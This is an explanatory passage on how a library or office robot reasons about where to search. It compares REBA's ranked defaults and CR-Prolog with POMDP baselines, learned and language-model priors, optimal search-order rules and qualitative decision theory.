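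A solver can find the smallest set of CR rules in two ways. It can try sets of increasing size, starting with the empty set, or it can treat every CR rule as optional, add a penalty for each one used, and search for the lowest total. Balai and colleagues programmed the second method and compared it with CRModels2, an existing solver that uses the first. On four planning problems for the Space Shuttle's control system, with more than 1,200 CR rules of which fewer than nine were needed, CRModels2 took between 6 and 31 seconds, while the penalty method took between 34 seconds and more than six hours. The penalty method did better on some problems that needed many CR rules, such as finding a 16-step path through a network. Exceptions to defaults should be rare, so trying small sets first seems the natural choice for a robot like this one.

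### From a new belief to a new plan

Sridharan and colleagues trace an errand step by step. The robot starts in the office with history H_a and plans to fetch the book from the main library. When the search there fails, the controller records in the history that the book was not in the main library at step 2.

The logician now has a longer version of H_d, with the robot's move in the middle. The move does not affect the book, so the same contradiction arises and the solver again assumes an exception to d1. The history also records that the robot has moved to the main library, so the new plan starts there. The plan is to go to the auxiliary library, grasp the book, return to the office and put the book down. The program has no rule for failed searches, and the robot simply solves the same planning problem again with one more observation.

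However, planning and CR rules can interfere with each other. The solver may use a CR rule whenever the program would otherwise have no answer set, and a planning program has no answer set when no plan of the permitted length reaches the goal. Suppose the solver first looks for a plan of one action, which is too short to fetch the book from either library. If the solver assumes exceptions to d1 and d2, then d3 implies that the book is in the office at the start, so the goal is already achieved. The robot would conclude that it had nothing to do, only because the real task takes more than one action.

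To prevent this, Sridharan and colleagues split the computation into two stages. The first leaves out the goal and finds how many exceptions the history requires. The second adds the goal and a constraint that rejects any answer set with more exceptions than that. The solver can then try longer plans without changing the robot's beliefs about the book.

The idea is sound, but the published constraint counts every abnormal default, including those that rule 3 blocks. H_a has two abnormal defaults, d2 and d3. The unwanted answer, with the book already in the office, also has two, d1 and d2, so the constraint does not exclude it. The constraint works as intended for the earlier design, in which the order is part of the conditions and only CR rules produce exceptions. With "prefer" statements, it has to count only the exceptions that come from CR rules.

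The robot repeats this cycle of planning, acting and observing until it reaches the goal or the logician finds no plan. REBA takes a single plan each time. Zhang, Sridharan and colleagues describe a variant in *Towards an Architecture for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning in Robotics* for cases with several plans, for instance because the book could be in several places. The logician sends all the plans to the probabilistic level, which selects the one with the lowest expected cost. This would let the robot choose between the kitchen and the bindery.

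### What the answer sets guarantee

Each answer set describes a possible past, with a state at step 0, the actions the robot recorded and the states that followed. Sridharan and colleagues prove that every such past obeys the rules of the domain. For example, no answer set describes a past in which the robot carried a book to the office but the book stayed in the library. The proof first shows that the state at step 0 is legitimate, whatever exceptions the solver has assumed, and then that each later state follows from the one before it by the rules about actions.

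The result requires a *well-founded* description, in which the basic properties, such as where things are, uniquely determine all the derived ones. A description isn't well-founded if two of its definitions each depend on the other being false, as in the earlier rules "q ← not p" and "p ← not q". All the examples in this case are well-founded.

The theorem excludes impossible pasts, but a possible past can still be false, and in H_d the book may really have been in the office. The theorem also gives no independent standard for which pasts are plausible, since Sridharan and colleagues define the acceptable pasts using the program's own answer sets. Zhang and colleagues define them separately, as the courses of events that fit all the observations and the defaults after adding the fewest possible extra facts about step 0. Their corresponding proposition is that these pasts match the answer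 sets exactly. This result is more informative because a reader can judge the definition without knowing anything about CR-Prolog.

### What the program leaves out

The defaults apply only to step 0. A designer cannot write that the staff usually return stray books to the main library overnight, because that default concerns later steps, where the program relies on inertia alone. Sridharan and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately. BC, another language for describing actions, allows defaults at any step, but they consider it more powerful than they need and report that it can be difficult to represent all the exceptions to such defaults as the domain grows. The restriction does little harm on an errand of a few minutes, but a robot that works in the building for weeks would need to start a new history from time to time so that its defaults could apply again.

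At the level of rooms, actions are also deterministic. Under the logician's rules, a move always reaches its destination and a grasp always succeeds, and the logician has a value for every room-level property at every step. Sridharan and colleagues defend these assumptions because they make planning fast, and call the resulting plans tentative. Under them, the logician cannot choose between plans by how likely their actions are to fail. It detects a failure only afterwards, when the controller reports that the expected state was not reached.

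When a history has several answer sets, a plan counts as a solution if it reaches the goal from just one of the possible current states. In the building with a bindery, a plan to fetch the book from the kitchen is acceptable even though the book may be in the bindery. A *conformant* plan is stricter and has to work from every possible state. No such plan exists here, because the robot cannot grasp a book that is in another room, and so no fixed sequence of moves and grasps works for both places. Trying one room and planning again after a failure is more practical, provided that a wrong guess wastes only time.

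The logician also treats every observation as true. Suppose the book is in the main library, but the camera missed it. The robot then searches the auxiliary library, the office and the kitchen, and finds nothing. Every place is now excluded, no set of exceptions restores consistency, and the robot reports that it cannot achieve the goal. The designer could add a CR rule that allows a search to have missed the book. But after the first failed search, the program could explain the result with one CR rule whether the camera missed the book or the book was never there, so it would have no basis for choosing between searching the same room again and moving on to the next.

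## The office trials: a robot with defaults against a robot with probabilities

REBA ranks the rooms and uses probabilities only for the search inside a room. Researchers debated whether an agent can do without numbers in this way long before anyone built such a robot.

In the 1969 paper that introduced the frame problem, McCarthy and Hayes agreed that a logical language for an agent would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events. But they had two objections to giving every statement a probability. One was that it is unclear which number would match people's conviction in statements with words such as "all" and "some". For example, a librarian may firmly believe that every book has a barcode and still expect that one has lost its label somewhere.

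The other objection was that the information needed to assign the numbers "is not ordinarily available". A language that required the numbers would therefore be "epistemologically inadequate", meaning an agent could not use it to write down the knowledge it actually has. The designer of a library robot may know that textbooks are usually in the main library without knowing whether "usually" means 60 or 95 per cent of the time.

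McCarthy and Hayes suggested an alternative, using the example of a phone call. Somebody who looks up a number and dials it normally gets through, but the page may be torn out or the phone system may be down. An agent could write "normally" in front of the conclusion, then infer that it "probably" holds, without attaching a number, if it is consistent with everything else the agent knows. The proposal resembles the defaults Reiter published eleven years later, but McCarthy and Hayes warned that it was very tentative and might prove useless.

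### Cheeseman's reply

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) answers objections of this kind by arguing that they confuse probabilities with frequencies. If a probability were a frequency, a doctor estimating the probability of a disease would need many earlier patients with exactly the same symptoms, and there may be none. Cheeseman instead defines probability as a measure of belief given particular evidence, so an agent can assign one however little evidence it has. Where data are missing, the agent should spread its belief as evenly as the evidence allows, which is the principle of *maximum entropy*.

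In Cheeseman's example, someone who knows that a die is fair gives a six a probability of 1/6. Someone who knows that the die is loaded, but not which number is most likely, should also say 1/6. Only the second person expects to revise the figure after watching some throws, but neither has claimed to know more than they do. Cheeseman adds that the starting values make little difference after a lot of new evidence.

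Cheeseman considered default logic suitable for some tasks, such as avoiding a long list of negative facts, but thought that it often forces reasoning about evidence into a logical form. He would replace "All birds fly unless proved otherwise" with "most birds fly", which an agent can weigh with whatever else it knows about the bird. A single proof is enough in logic, whereas a probability calculation has to combine all the relevant lines of reasoning. An agent may treat a statement as certain when its probability is close to 1, because logic is easier to use, but he regarded this as an approximation. On that view, the designer of a default has assumed that exceptions are rare enough to ignore, but the rule doesn't record how rare they are, so nobody can check the assumption later.

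Cheeseman conceded that an agent choosing only among alternatives can manage with statements such as "this is more probable than that". It needs numbers if it may also choose none of them, because even the best alternative may be too unlikely to be worth acting on. A robot that has to search one of the rooms can therefore rely on a ranking, but if it may instead report the book as lost, it needs to know how likely it is to find the book.

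This only partly answers the objection about missing numbers. Cheeseman shows that an agent can always produce a number, but the number may not reflect what the designer knows. If we know only that there are four rooms, maximum entropy gives each a probability of 0.25. Suppose we also know that the main library is at least as likely as the auxiliary library, which is at least as likely as the office, which is at least as likely as the fourth room. The most even distribution that satisfies these conditions is still 0.25 for each room, so the ranking has no effect. We could instead average all the distributions that respect the ranking, which gives about 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. These numbers are usable, but the gaps between them come from the averaging, not from anything known about the building.

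### What a POMDP computes

The robots that competed against REBA used probabilities throughout, in the form of a POMDP. Zhang and Sridharan (2013), in *Combining Answer Set Programming and POMDPs for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, give a simple version for finding an object on a map divided into N cells. It has six parts:

- a set of *states*, one for each cell the object could be in;
- a set of *actions*, one for going to each cell and examining it;
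- a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a set of *observations*, here "present" and "absent";
- an *observation function*, which gives the probability of each observation for every action and state;
- a *reward function*, which scores the result of each action, here by how much it reduces the robot's uncertainty.

The robot cannot see the state directly, so it keeps a *belief state*, a degree of belief for every state. A program called a solver computes a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each belief state the robot might reach. In REBA, the solver computes the policy for picking up a textbook from a reward of 100 for stopping with the book in hand, −100 for stopping without it and −1 for every other action. The robot can therefore weigh the −1 for another look against the risk of giving up too early, which it could not do with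 only a ranked list.

This becomes slow to compute because the model needs a state for every combination of properties. With m properties that can each take k values, there are k^m states. In the four-room building, leaving out books in the robot's hand, the 256 states for one book become 4,096 with two books and about 18 trillion with ten. Even for the approximate type of solver that Sridharan and colleagues use, the work in each step grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so one more book multiplies it by about 256. Exact solvers scale worse, because their work can also grow exponentially with the number of different observations.

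Zooming reduces the number of states from k^m to k^(βm) when only a fraction β of the properties matters for the current action. With 100 yes-or-no properties, two of which matter, the number falls from about 10^30 to four.

### Four programs in a simulated office

Sridharan and colleagues wanted to show that REBA is easier to design than a purely probabilistic robot, that it reaches its goals more reliably and efficiently, and that its defaults work better than either no defaults or fixed probabilities. They compared four programs on the task of finding an object and moving it to a given place.

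| Program | What it knows about usual places | How it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| REBA | ranked defaults | logic between rooms, a POMDP for each action |
| REBA without defaults | nothing, so it tries the nearest place first | as REBA |
| POMDP-1 | nothing | a POMDP over the cells of the building |
| POMDP-2 | a fixed probability for each default | as POMDP-1 |

In the first simulations, every room had four cells. The robot knew its own location but not the object's, and POMDP-1 was limited to 50 actions. Sridharan and colleagues varied the size of the building and the solver's time limit for computing a policy, and averaged 1,000 trials for each data point. As the number of cells grew, POMDP-1 needed more actions and reached its goal less often than REBA. Its solver could no longer find good policies in the time available, and a single false sighting could spoil a trial. REBA recovered from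 such errors more easily because it searched only one room at a time.

This shows that REBA works better than POMDP-1 in large buildings, but not why. The two programs use different knowledge and divide up the problem differently, and either difference could explain the result.

Comparing REBA with and without defaults separates the effect of the defaults from the effect of dividing the problem, since both versions divide it in the same way but only one has information about where things usually are. With 10,000 trials for each data point, the defaults considerably reduced the number of actions. This is good evidence that the defaults are useful, but any reasonably accurate information about usual locations should help, including probabilities.

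Another set of simulations measured planning time as the designers added rooms and objects. Planning was much faster when the program used only the knowledge relevant to its goal than when it used all its knowledge. If the robot knows an object's default place, for example, it can plan to fetch the object without considering the other rooms.

### When the defaults become probabilities

POMDP-2 is the most interesting rival because it replaces each default with a statement such as "textbooks are in the library with probability 0.9". Sridharan and colleagues tried different values for this probability. Higher values led to fewer actions and more successes when every object was in its default place, although the benefit levelled off at the upper end. They had the opposite effect when no object was in its default place.

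A small calculation shows how setting a probability too high wastes time. Suppose the textbook is not in the main library, and the robot always searches the room it considers most likely. As before, its camera misses a book one time in ten, and we assume searches are independent. The three other rooms start with equal shares of the remaining probability.

| Starting probability for the main library | After one failed search | After two | After three | Searches before it leaves |
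|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | – | – | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 | – | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 3 |

With a starting value of 0.90, the main library still has a probability of 0.47 after the first failed search, against about 0.18 for each of the other rooms, so the robot searches it again. REBA's logician drops the main library as soon as the controller reports that the search has failed. But searching three times is sensible if 99 in 100 textbooks are in the main library, because the camera is then more likely to have missed the book than the book is to be elsewhere. The result in the bottom row follows correctly from Bayes' rule, and the robot wastes time only if the starting value is wrong.

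Sridharan and colleagues tested this too, by varying how many objects were in their default places. When the probabilities in POMDP-2 matched the true proportions, its success rate rose and approached REBA's. This is probably the most important result of the trials, because it means a robot with accurate probabilities can do nearly as well as one with ranked defaults.

Their argument for defaults is therefore mainly that accurate probabilities take a lot of time and effort to obtain, can change, and make a robot's behaviour hard to predict when its success depends on them. They also find it difficult to express a ranked series of defaults as probabilities. McCarthy and Hayes would have agreed with most of this. But defaults can go out of date as well. If the staff move all the textbooks to the auxiliary library, REBA will start every errand in the wrong room until somebody changes the ranking,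 whereas a robot that updates its probabilities between errands could learn to go to the right one.

### Fifteen paired trials on each robot

Sridharan and colleagues also tried REBA on two wheeled robots. The first, a Peoplebot, ran 50 trials on two floors of a computer science department. On one floor it dealt with 15 rooms, including offices, laboratories and a corridor. It found objects with a stereo camera. Because the trials did not test grasping, it held out its gripper and asked a person to put the object in it.

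The second robot, a Turtlebot, ran 40 trials as a butler in three rooms of an electrical engineering department. In one trial it went to the kitchen for a bag of crisps, asked somebody to place the bag on top of it, and drove back. It was then told that it had brought chocolates. It concluded that the person in the kitchen had made a mistake and returned for the crisps.

Some of these trials were *paired*, so that REBA and POMDP-1 each did the same errand, with the same starting point, target and object locations. One random errand may be much longer than another, and pairing removes that source of variation.

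- On the Peoplebot, POMDP-1 took on average 1.64 times as long as REBA over 15 paired trials. In other words, REBA took 39 per cent less time. The p-value was 0.0023, which means that a difference at least this large would be very unlikely if the programs were equally fast.
- On the Turtlebot, POMDP-1 took on average 2.3 times as long over 15 paired trials, so REBA took about 57 per cent less time. This difference was also statistically significant.

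A single POMDP over 15 rooms would have been too large to solve, so in the physical trials POMDP-1 used a hierarchy of smaller POMDPs from the group's earlier work. This made it a stronger baseline than the version in the simulations, but it still had no information about where things usually are. We therefore cannot tell from these times how REBA would compare with a robot that had good probabilities. POMDP-2 could have helped to answer that question, but it ran only in the simulations.

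### What the four programs leave untested

The trials compare a robot that uses probabilities for small problems with one that uses them for the whole building. They are not a contest between logic and probability, because REBA uses POMDPs too.

They also leave out a fifth program that would test the ranking better. It would divide the problem as REBA does, but use probabilities to choose between rooms. That choice involves very few states. For one textbook in four rooms, the robot only needs to keep four numbers and update them after each search, as the first section did by hand. A POMDP over all the cells has k^m states, which is a good reason to divide the problem but not to avoid probabilities when choosing between rooms.

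Another limitation is that a designer chose the probabilities in POMDP-2 and they stayed fixed from one errand to the next. Cheeseman would not have recommended this, because he distrusted estimates from experts, who may give a completely different number when asked again, and wanted programs to infer probabilities from data. POMDP-2 tests what happens when a designer guesses, which is a realistic situation but not the best that a probabilistic approach can do.

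The evidence for simpler design is weaker than the evidence for speed. Sridharan and colleagues examined simplicity only through example runs, such as fetching a cup from the kitchen and finding the textbook in the auxiliary library after the first search fails. The examples make it plausible that REBA's mistakes are easier to trace, since each part of the program uses only the knowledge relevant to its task. But nobody measured how long either system took to build, or asked programmers to find a fault in both.

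### Numbers from facts about other objects

Before REBA, Zhang and Sridharan, two members of the same group, had tried a design that did put probabilities on rooms. They calculated these from an ASP knowledge base, so no expert had to estimate them. They treated known objects of a certain kind in a room as evidence that another object of that kind was there too.

A room's support for the target starts at ln(a) + 1, where a is the number of known objects of the target's own class in the room, or at 0 if there are none. Objects of related classes add a smaller amount, which falls as the number of neighbouring classes in the hierarchy increases. Each room's probability is its support divided by the total support for all rooms.

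Suppose the robot knows of 100 textbooks in the main library, 20 in the auxiliary library, three in the office and none in the kitchen. The supports are about 5.6, 4.0, 2.1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0. Using the proportions directly would give 0.81, 0.16, 0.02 and 0. Both methods rank the rooms in the same order but assign them very different probabilities. The logarithm comes from Fechner's law, a rule about how strongly people perceive a stimulus, and Zhang and Sridharan offer no reason why it should also describe where books are.

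The zero for the kitchen is a more serious problem. By Bayes' rule, a probability of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever the robot observes, so the robot would never expect to find a textbook there. In REBA, the kitchen is just the last place on the list. A designer can avoid the zero by giving every room at least a small probability, but then has to choose that number.

An advantage of this design is that it separates which room an object is in from whether it is in the building at all. A second set of probabilities tracks whether the object is in the building, so the robot can give up early after failed searches. Cheeseman thought an order was insufficient for this kind of decision.

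### Learning where things are

By 2026, robots could also learn such probabilities from examples. Arnob, Merlin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search*, trained a neural network on 500 simulated homes. The network takes the names of a room, a container and an object, and estimates the probability that the object is in that container. Containers include tables and shelves as well as cupboards. A planner combines these probabilities with the distances to find the shortest expected search.

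In 200 trials in homes the network had not seen, this reduced the total cost by 59.9 per cent compared with always searching the nearest container. That nearest-first strategy is much like REBA without defaults, which also tries the closest place first. So both groups found that knowing where things usually are makes a large difference, one using rules a designer wrote and the other using numbers a program learned.

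Arnob and colleagues say that one large POMDP containing these numbers would scale poorly with the size of the home and the complexity of the task, so their planner treats "find the mug" as a single action that always succeeds and has a known expected cost. It can then plan the rest of the task with ordinary logical methods. For instance, it can have the robot deliver the coffee grounds first if that puts the robot in a better place to start looking for the mug. Like REBA, this design confines the uncertainty to one part of the problem and plans the rest as if everything were certain.

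But the two designs use probabilities for different uncertainties. REBA ranks where the book might be and uses probabilities for whether the camera will see it. Arnob and colleagues use probabilities for where the mug is, and assume that the robot will see it when it gets there. In their simulations, searching a container reveals what it holds, and in the trials on a real robot, markers on the objects made them easy to recognise. We can learn little from either result about a robot that is unsure both of where the object is and of what it has seen.

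### Borrowing numbers from a language model

A robot may not even need its own training data. In *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments*, Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026) ask a language model how likely the object is to be in each container, and give these estimates to a similar planner. In 150 simulated homes, their method performed up to 39.2 per cent better than an optimistic, greedy strategy and up to 11.8 per cent better than asking the language model directly where to look next. Trials with a real robot in an apartment showed similar improvements.

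The second comparison bears more directly on whether a robot needs numbers or only an order. The robot did modestly better with probabilities than when a language model simply named the next place to search. However, with the probabilities it also had a planner that looks several steps ahead and accounts for distances, so the improvement isn't due to the numbers alone. The next case deals with how factors such as distance can change the best order.

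Paudel and colleagues also address the complaint that probabilities may not suit the building where the robot works. Once the robot has found an object, it calculates how far it would have travelled if it had used another language model or a differently worded question. Over many errands it learns to prefer the model and wording whose estimates lead to the shortest searches. This reduced the average distance travelled by 6.5 per cent compared with a standard method of learning by trial and error. The robot can therefore detect that one set of probabilities works better than another, although this does not make the individual probabilities accurate.

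These results weaken McCarthy and Hayes's claim that the numbers are not ordinarily available. For a mug in a home, a program can now get a useful estimate without anybody counting mugs. The case of the textbook is less clear. Arnob and colleagues trained and tested their network on homes from the same generator, ProcTHOR, so the two sets of homes probably followed the same patterns. A language model can supply the fact that textbooks are often in libraries, but not the fact that this department moved its textbooks to the auxiliary library last week. For such local arrangements, one sentence from a member of staff is better evidence than any general estimate, and a designer can write it down as a default.

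### The cost has not gone away

Better estimates do not reduce the number of states. *Knowing Where to Look* (2026), which is about finding objects from descriptions such as "find the stapler", still treats the exact update of the belief state and the exact solution as intractable. Its robot therefore keeps an approximate map of where the object may be, and combines evidence from the shape of the scene with estimates from a model that interprets images.

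Other recent planners divide the problem or search only part of it. *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) uses tree search, which examines selected sequences of actions and observations instead of computing a policy for every belief state. *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) uses two levels, as REBA does, but both use probabilities. The upper level chooses the order in which to look for several objects, considering which objects and pieces of furniture tend to go together, and the lower level plans the robot's movements. A planner can therefore divide the problem and still use probabilities at every level, which supports the suspicion that much of REBA's advantage over POMDP-1 came from the division and not from the defaults.

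Numbers also make it easier to combine several kinds of evidence. In *LEGS-POMDP* (2026), a person describes an object and points towards it, and both the words and the gesture may be ambiguous. The robot adds up weighted scores for the words, the gesture and the camera's detections, and updates a single belief state. A ranked list of defaults has no natural way to do this. If the person points vaguely at a place between the office and the kitchen, a designer would need a separate rule for how much the gesture should count against the default that textbooks are in the main library.

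The search trials of Arnob and colleagues and of Paudel and colleagues did not include a robot with a ranked list of defaults, and the office trials did not include one with learned probabilities, so the two approaches still have not been compared directly. Simple rules can be tested alongside borrowed numbers, as *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) does for positions inside a room. It compares layouts generated by language models with the rule that objects stand within 15 centimetres of a wall, and scores each by how much of the room the robot has to search before it finds the object. The equivalent for the textbook would be to give one robot REBA's ranking and an otherwise identical robot a set of learned probabilities, and to test both before and after the staff move the books.

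## Which room to search first: when an order is enough

The office trials did not test whether a robot needs numbers to choose between rooms, but we can work this out on paper for a single textbook. We use the invented probabilities from the first section: 0.58 for the main library, 0.30 for the auxiliary library, 0.10 for the office and 0.02 for the kitchen. We assume for now that searching a room always finds the book if it is there, and that every room takes equally long to search.

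A robot that follows its ranked list needs 0.58 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.56 searches on average. No other order does better. If a plan puts a less likely room immediately before a more likely one, swapping them lowers the average, because the swap saves a search if the book is in the more likely room and adds one if it is in the other. A series of such swaps turns any plan into the ranked list.

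The argument depends only on which of two probabilities is larger. If the probabilities were 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, searching in ranked order would still be the best plan, although it would save only 0.2 searches on average over the reverse order (2.4 versus 2.6). The robot would need the probabilities to calculate this saving, but it can follow the ranking without them.

### When one room takes longer

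Now let the main library take 10 minutes to search and each of the other rooms 2. If the robot follows its defaults, the expected time is

0.58 × 10 + 0.30 × 12 + 0.10 × 14 + 0.02 × 16 = 11.12 minutes.

If it starts with the auxiliary library and then goes on to the main library, the office and the kitchen, the expected time is

0.30 × 2 + 0.58 × 12 + 0.10 × 14 + 0.02 × 16 = 9.28 minutes.

So the robot should not start in the room where it expects to find the book. It should search the rooms in order of probability divided by search time, highest first, as the same kind of swap shows. Suppose two consecutive rooms in a plan have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and search times t₁ and t₂. Searching room 1 first wastes t₁ minutes if the book is in room 2, an expected waste of p₂t₁. Searching room 2 first has an expected waste of p₁t₂. Room 1 should therefore come first if p₂t₁ is less than p₁t₂, that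 is, if p₁/t₁ is greater than p₂/t₂.

| Room | Probability | Minutes | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary library | 0.30 | 2 | 0.150 |
| Main library | 0.58 | 10 | 0.058 |
| Office | 0.10 | 2 | 0.050 |
| Kitchen | 0.02 | 2 | 0.010 |

*A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces this rule to an exercise in a 1957 book by Richard Bellman and notes that it is equivalent to Smith's 1956 rule for scheduling jobs.

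The ranking alone no longer determines the plan. If the probabilities were 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, the rooms would be ranked the same by probability, but the robot should search the main library first, because it would score 0.080 per minute against 0.075 for the auxiliary library. The robot still does not need four exact probabilities. The three small rooms take equally long to search, so the ranking gives their search order. The main library takes five times as long, so to place it among them, the robot only needs to know whether it is more than five times as likely as each of the others.

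Rough numbers are often good enough for choosing a search order. A robot that used the averaged figures from the previous section, 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, would search the auxiliary library, the office, the main library and the kitchen, in that order. If the shared probabilities are correct, this takes 9.44 minutes, only about 10 seconds more than the best plan.

By contrast, the ranked list is hardly better than no information. Lidbetter treats the search as a game against an opponent who chooses where to hide the target. One of the searcher's best strategies is to arrange the rooms in a circle, pick a starting room at random with probability proportional to its search time, and search the rooms in order from there. For these four rooms, that takes 11.5 minutes on average wherever the book is. Following the defaults takes 11.12 minutes, so knowing the usual places saves the robot 23 seconds.

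### Searches that can miss the book

Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, extends the rule to searches that may miss the target even when they look in the right place. He plots the total probability of having found the target against the total cost so far. Each look adds a step to the graph, as wide as the cost of the look and as high as its chance of finding the target. The expected cost is the area above the steps. Every plan worth considering contains the same steps in a different order, and the area is smallest when the steepest steps come first. The rule is therefore to look next wherever the chance of finding the target, given the failures so far, is highest relative to the cost.

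If the camera misses a book one time in ten, a second look in the auxiliary library has a 0.30 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027 chance of finding it, or 0.0135 per minute, compared with 0.009 per minute for a first look in the kitchen. The robot should search the auxiliary library twice before trying the kitchen.

The rule assumes each room takes the same time wherever it comes in the order. But if most of the 10 minutes is the walk to the main library, the time depends on where the robot is coming from, and an office next to the library may be worth searching on the way. Sorting by a ratio then no longer guarantees the best plan, which is why the planners from Arnob and colleagues and from Paudel and colleagues compare whole routes.

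### When a mistake is expensive

Search time is a mild example of a general difficulty. To calculate the expected loss of an action, the agent multiplies the loss in each possible situation by the probability of that situation and adds the results. A default specifies which situation is typical, but an unlikely situation can account for most of the total if the loss there is high enough.

Suppose the robot passes a staircase door that is usually shut. Driving past at full speed saves a minute, but if the door is open, the robot falls down the stairs, and the repair costs as much as 3,000 minutes of its work. Full speed is worth it only if the door is open less than one time in 3,000. If it is open one time in 1,000, the robot saves one minute but loses three on average. It should therefore slow down, even though the default is right 999 times out of 1,000.

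### Deciding from orderings alone

Dubois, Fargier and colleagues (2002), in *Qualitative decision theory*, examine how far an agent can avoid this by ranking outcomes as well as situations, still without numbers. They start from Leonard Savage's theory of decisions, in which an *act* assigns a consequence to every state of the world. In the book search, the acts are search plans, the states are the places where the book may be, and the consequences are the times it takes to find it. Savage's axioms imply that a rational agent behaves as if it were maximising an expected value. Dubois and colleagues keep many of those axioms but allow no numbers for likelihood or value, and no common scale for comparing the two.

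Fargier (2013) states the central axiom in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*. The preference between two acts may depend only on which of them has the better consequence in each state, not on how much better it is. This leaves essentially one decision rule: prefer act f to act g if the states in which f does better are, taken together, more likely than the states in which g does better.

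Of the two plans above, starting with the main library saves 2 minutes if the book is there, and starting with the auxiliary library saves 10 minutes if the book is there. The plans tie in the other two states. The rule compares 0.58 with 0.30 and selects the slower plan, and it would do so however long the main library took to search.

The rule can also lead to contradictions when combined with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a book is in room A, B or C with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and each room takes equally long to search. The table shows the number of searches for each of three plans.

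| Plan | Book in A | Book in B | Book in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The plan A, B, C beats C, A, B if the book is in A or B (probability 0.75). C, A, B beats B, C, A if the book is in A or C (0.65). But B, C, A beats A, B, C if the book is in B or C (0.60). The preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no best plan, even though A, B, C has the lowest expected number of searches. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, with rooms in place of voters.

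To break the circle, the agent has to prefer A, B, C to B, C, A as well, which requires A to be more likely than B and C together. Dubois and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent distinguishes at least three levels of consequence and its strict preferences are never circular, its notion of likelihood has to behave like the orderings of normality behind the rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, and cannot in general behave like probability. An agent that decides by orderings alone is therefore committed to reasoning with defaults. This result gives default reasoning a foundation, but it has a drawback for making decisions.

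A more plausible state has to outweigh any number of less plausible ones. The agent then chooses between two acts by looking only at the most plausible states in which they differ. So it drives past the staircase at full speed, because the door is normally shut. The four shared probabilities happen to fit this pattern, since each is larger than all the smaller ones combined. The rule therefore produces no circle for them and follows the main library.

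Ties in plausibility can leave the agent unable to choose between plans. If ten rooms are equally plausible, no group of them counts as more plausible than any single room, so a plan that is faster in nine of the rooms and slower in the tenth is not preferred. The agent can avoid this indecision by ranking the rooms more finely, but then the top-ranked room alone determines which plan it prefers.

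Dubois and Fargier, in their survey *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, describe the same two faults and add another for rules that do place plausibility and value on a common scale. Such rules can weigh a risk against a stake, but with only a few levels on the scale, they rank many different acts as equal. In another survey, *Decision, Non-monotonicreasoning, possibilistic logic*, Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues call the purely ordinal approach "ineffective for practical decision". This seems fair in general, but the theorem concerns agents that use orderings for everything. An agent can form its beliefs with defaults and choose its actions in some other way.

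### Replies for a defender of defaults

The designer can work out the best search order once, using rough numbers, and give the robot the resulting list: auxiliary library, main library, office, kitchen. The robot then needs no probabilities while it works. It does need a second list that ranks the rooms by likelihood, because it should still answer "the main library" when somebody asks where the book probably is. The search list also has to change whenever the search times do, for instance when half of the main library closes for repairs.

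A designer may also decide that the difference doesn't matter. Following the defaults adds 1.84 minutes per errand here, or about three hours over 100 errands, and collecting good probabilities might take longer than that.

For the staircase, the natural reply is a separate rule about grave risks. Sridharan, Gelfond and colleagues (2015), in *Mixing Non-Monotonic Logical Reasoning and Probabilistic Planning for Robots*, use statements of the form "impossible a if p" to exclude actions, such as grasping an object in another room. A designer can exclude dangerous actions in the same way. As an ASP constraint, the rule for the staircase could be:

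```
← occurs(drive_fast, T), not seen_shut(stair_door, T).
```

The condition has to be "seen_shut", not "shut", because the robot assumes by default that the door is shut. It would derive "shut" without looking, and the safety rule would never apply. McCarthy's rule for the school bus has the same weakness if the program also contains a default that no train is coming.

A strict constraint may leave the robot with no plan at all. *Weak constraints*, which attach a penalty to an answer set instead of rejecting it, are more flexible. In the notation that Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, use, the staircase becomes:

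```
:~ drive_fast, not seen_shut.  [1@2]
:~ minutes(M).                 [M@1]
```

The number after the @ sign is a level. The solver first minimises the penalties at level 2 and uses level 1 only to choose among plans that tie at level 2. The robot therefore never takes the risk just to save time, but it may still do so if every plan that reaches the goal involves the risk.

This works well for a few known dangers. But nearly every action carries some small chance of disaster, and a robot that had to avoid all such risks could do almost nothing. The designer has to decide which risks belong at level 2, which means weighing, at least roughly, how likely each disaster is against how bad it would be. It is often sensible for the designer to make this comparison instead of the robot.

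### Turning defaults into a prior

If the robot itself has to weigh costs, it needs probabilities for at least some of its beliefs. The logical program can supply these by producing the *prior*, the probabilities a probabilistic planner starts with. The fixed values in the POMDP-2 trials were a crude version of this. Zhang and Sridharan derive the prior from the facts in an answer set, using the logarithmic formula described earlier. The robot then multiplies the prior for each room by the planner's own probability for that room and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

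In a simulated office, a robot that used logic alone and knew half of the relevant facts picked the right room in 70 per cent of trials, and the right room was among its top two choices in 95 per cent. When the combined system had every fact except the target's position, it located the target in 96 per cent of trials. But very limited knowledge sometimes led the robot to irrelevant places, which used up its time. On a physical robot, with 30 trials for each target object, the planner took about 1.6 times as long without the prior as with it.

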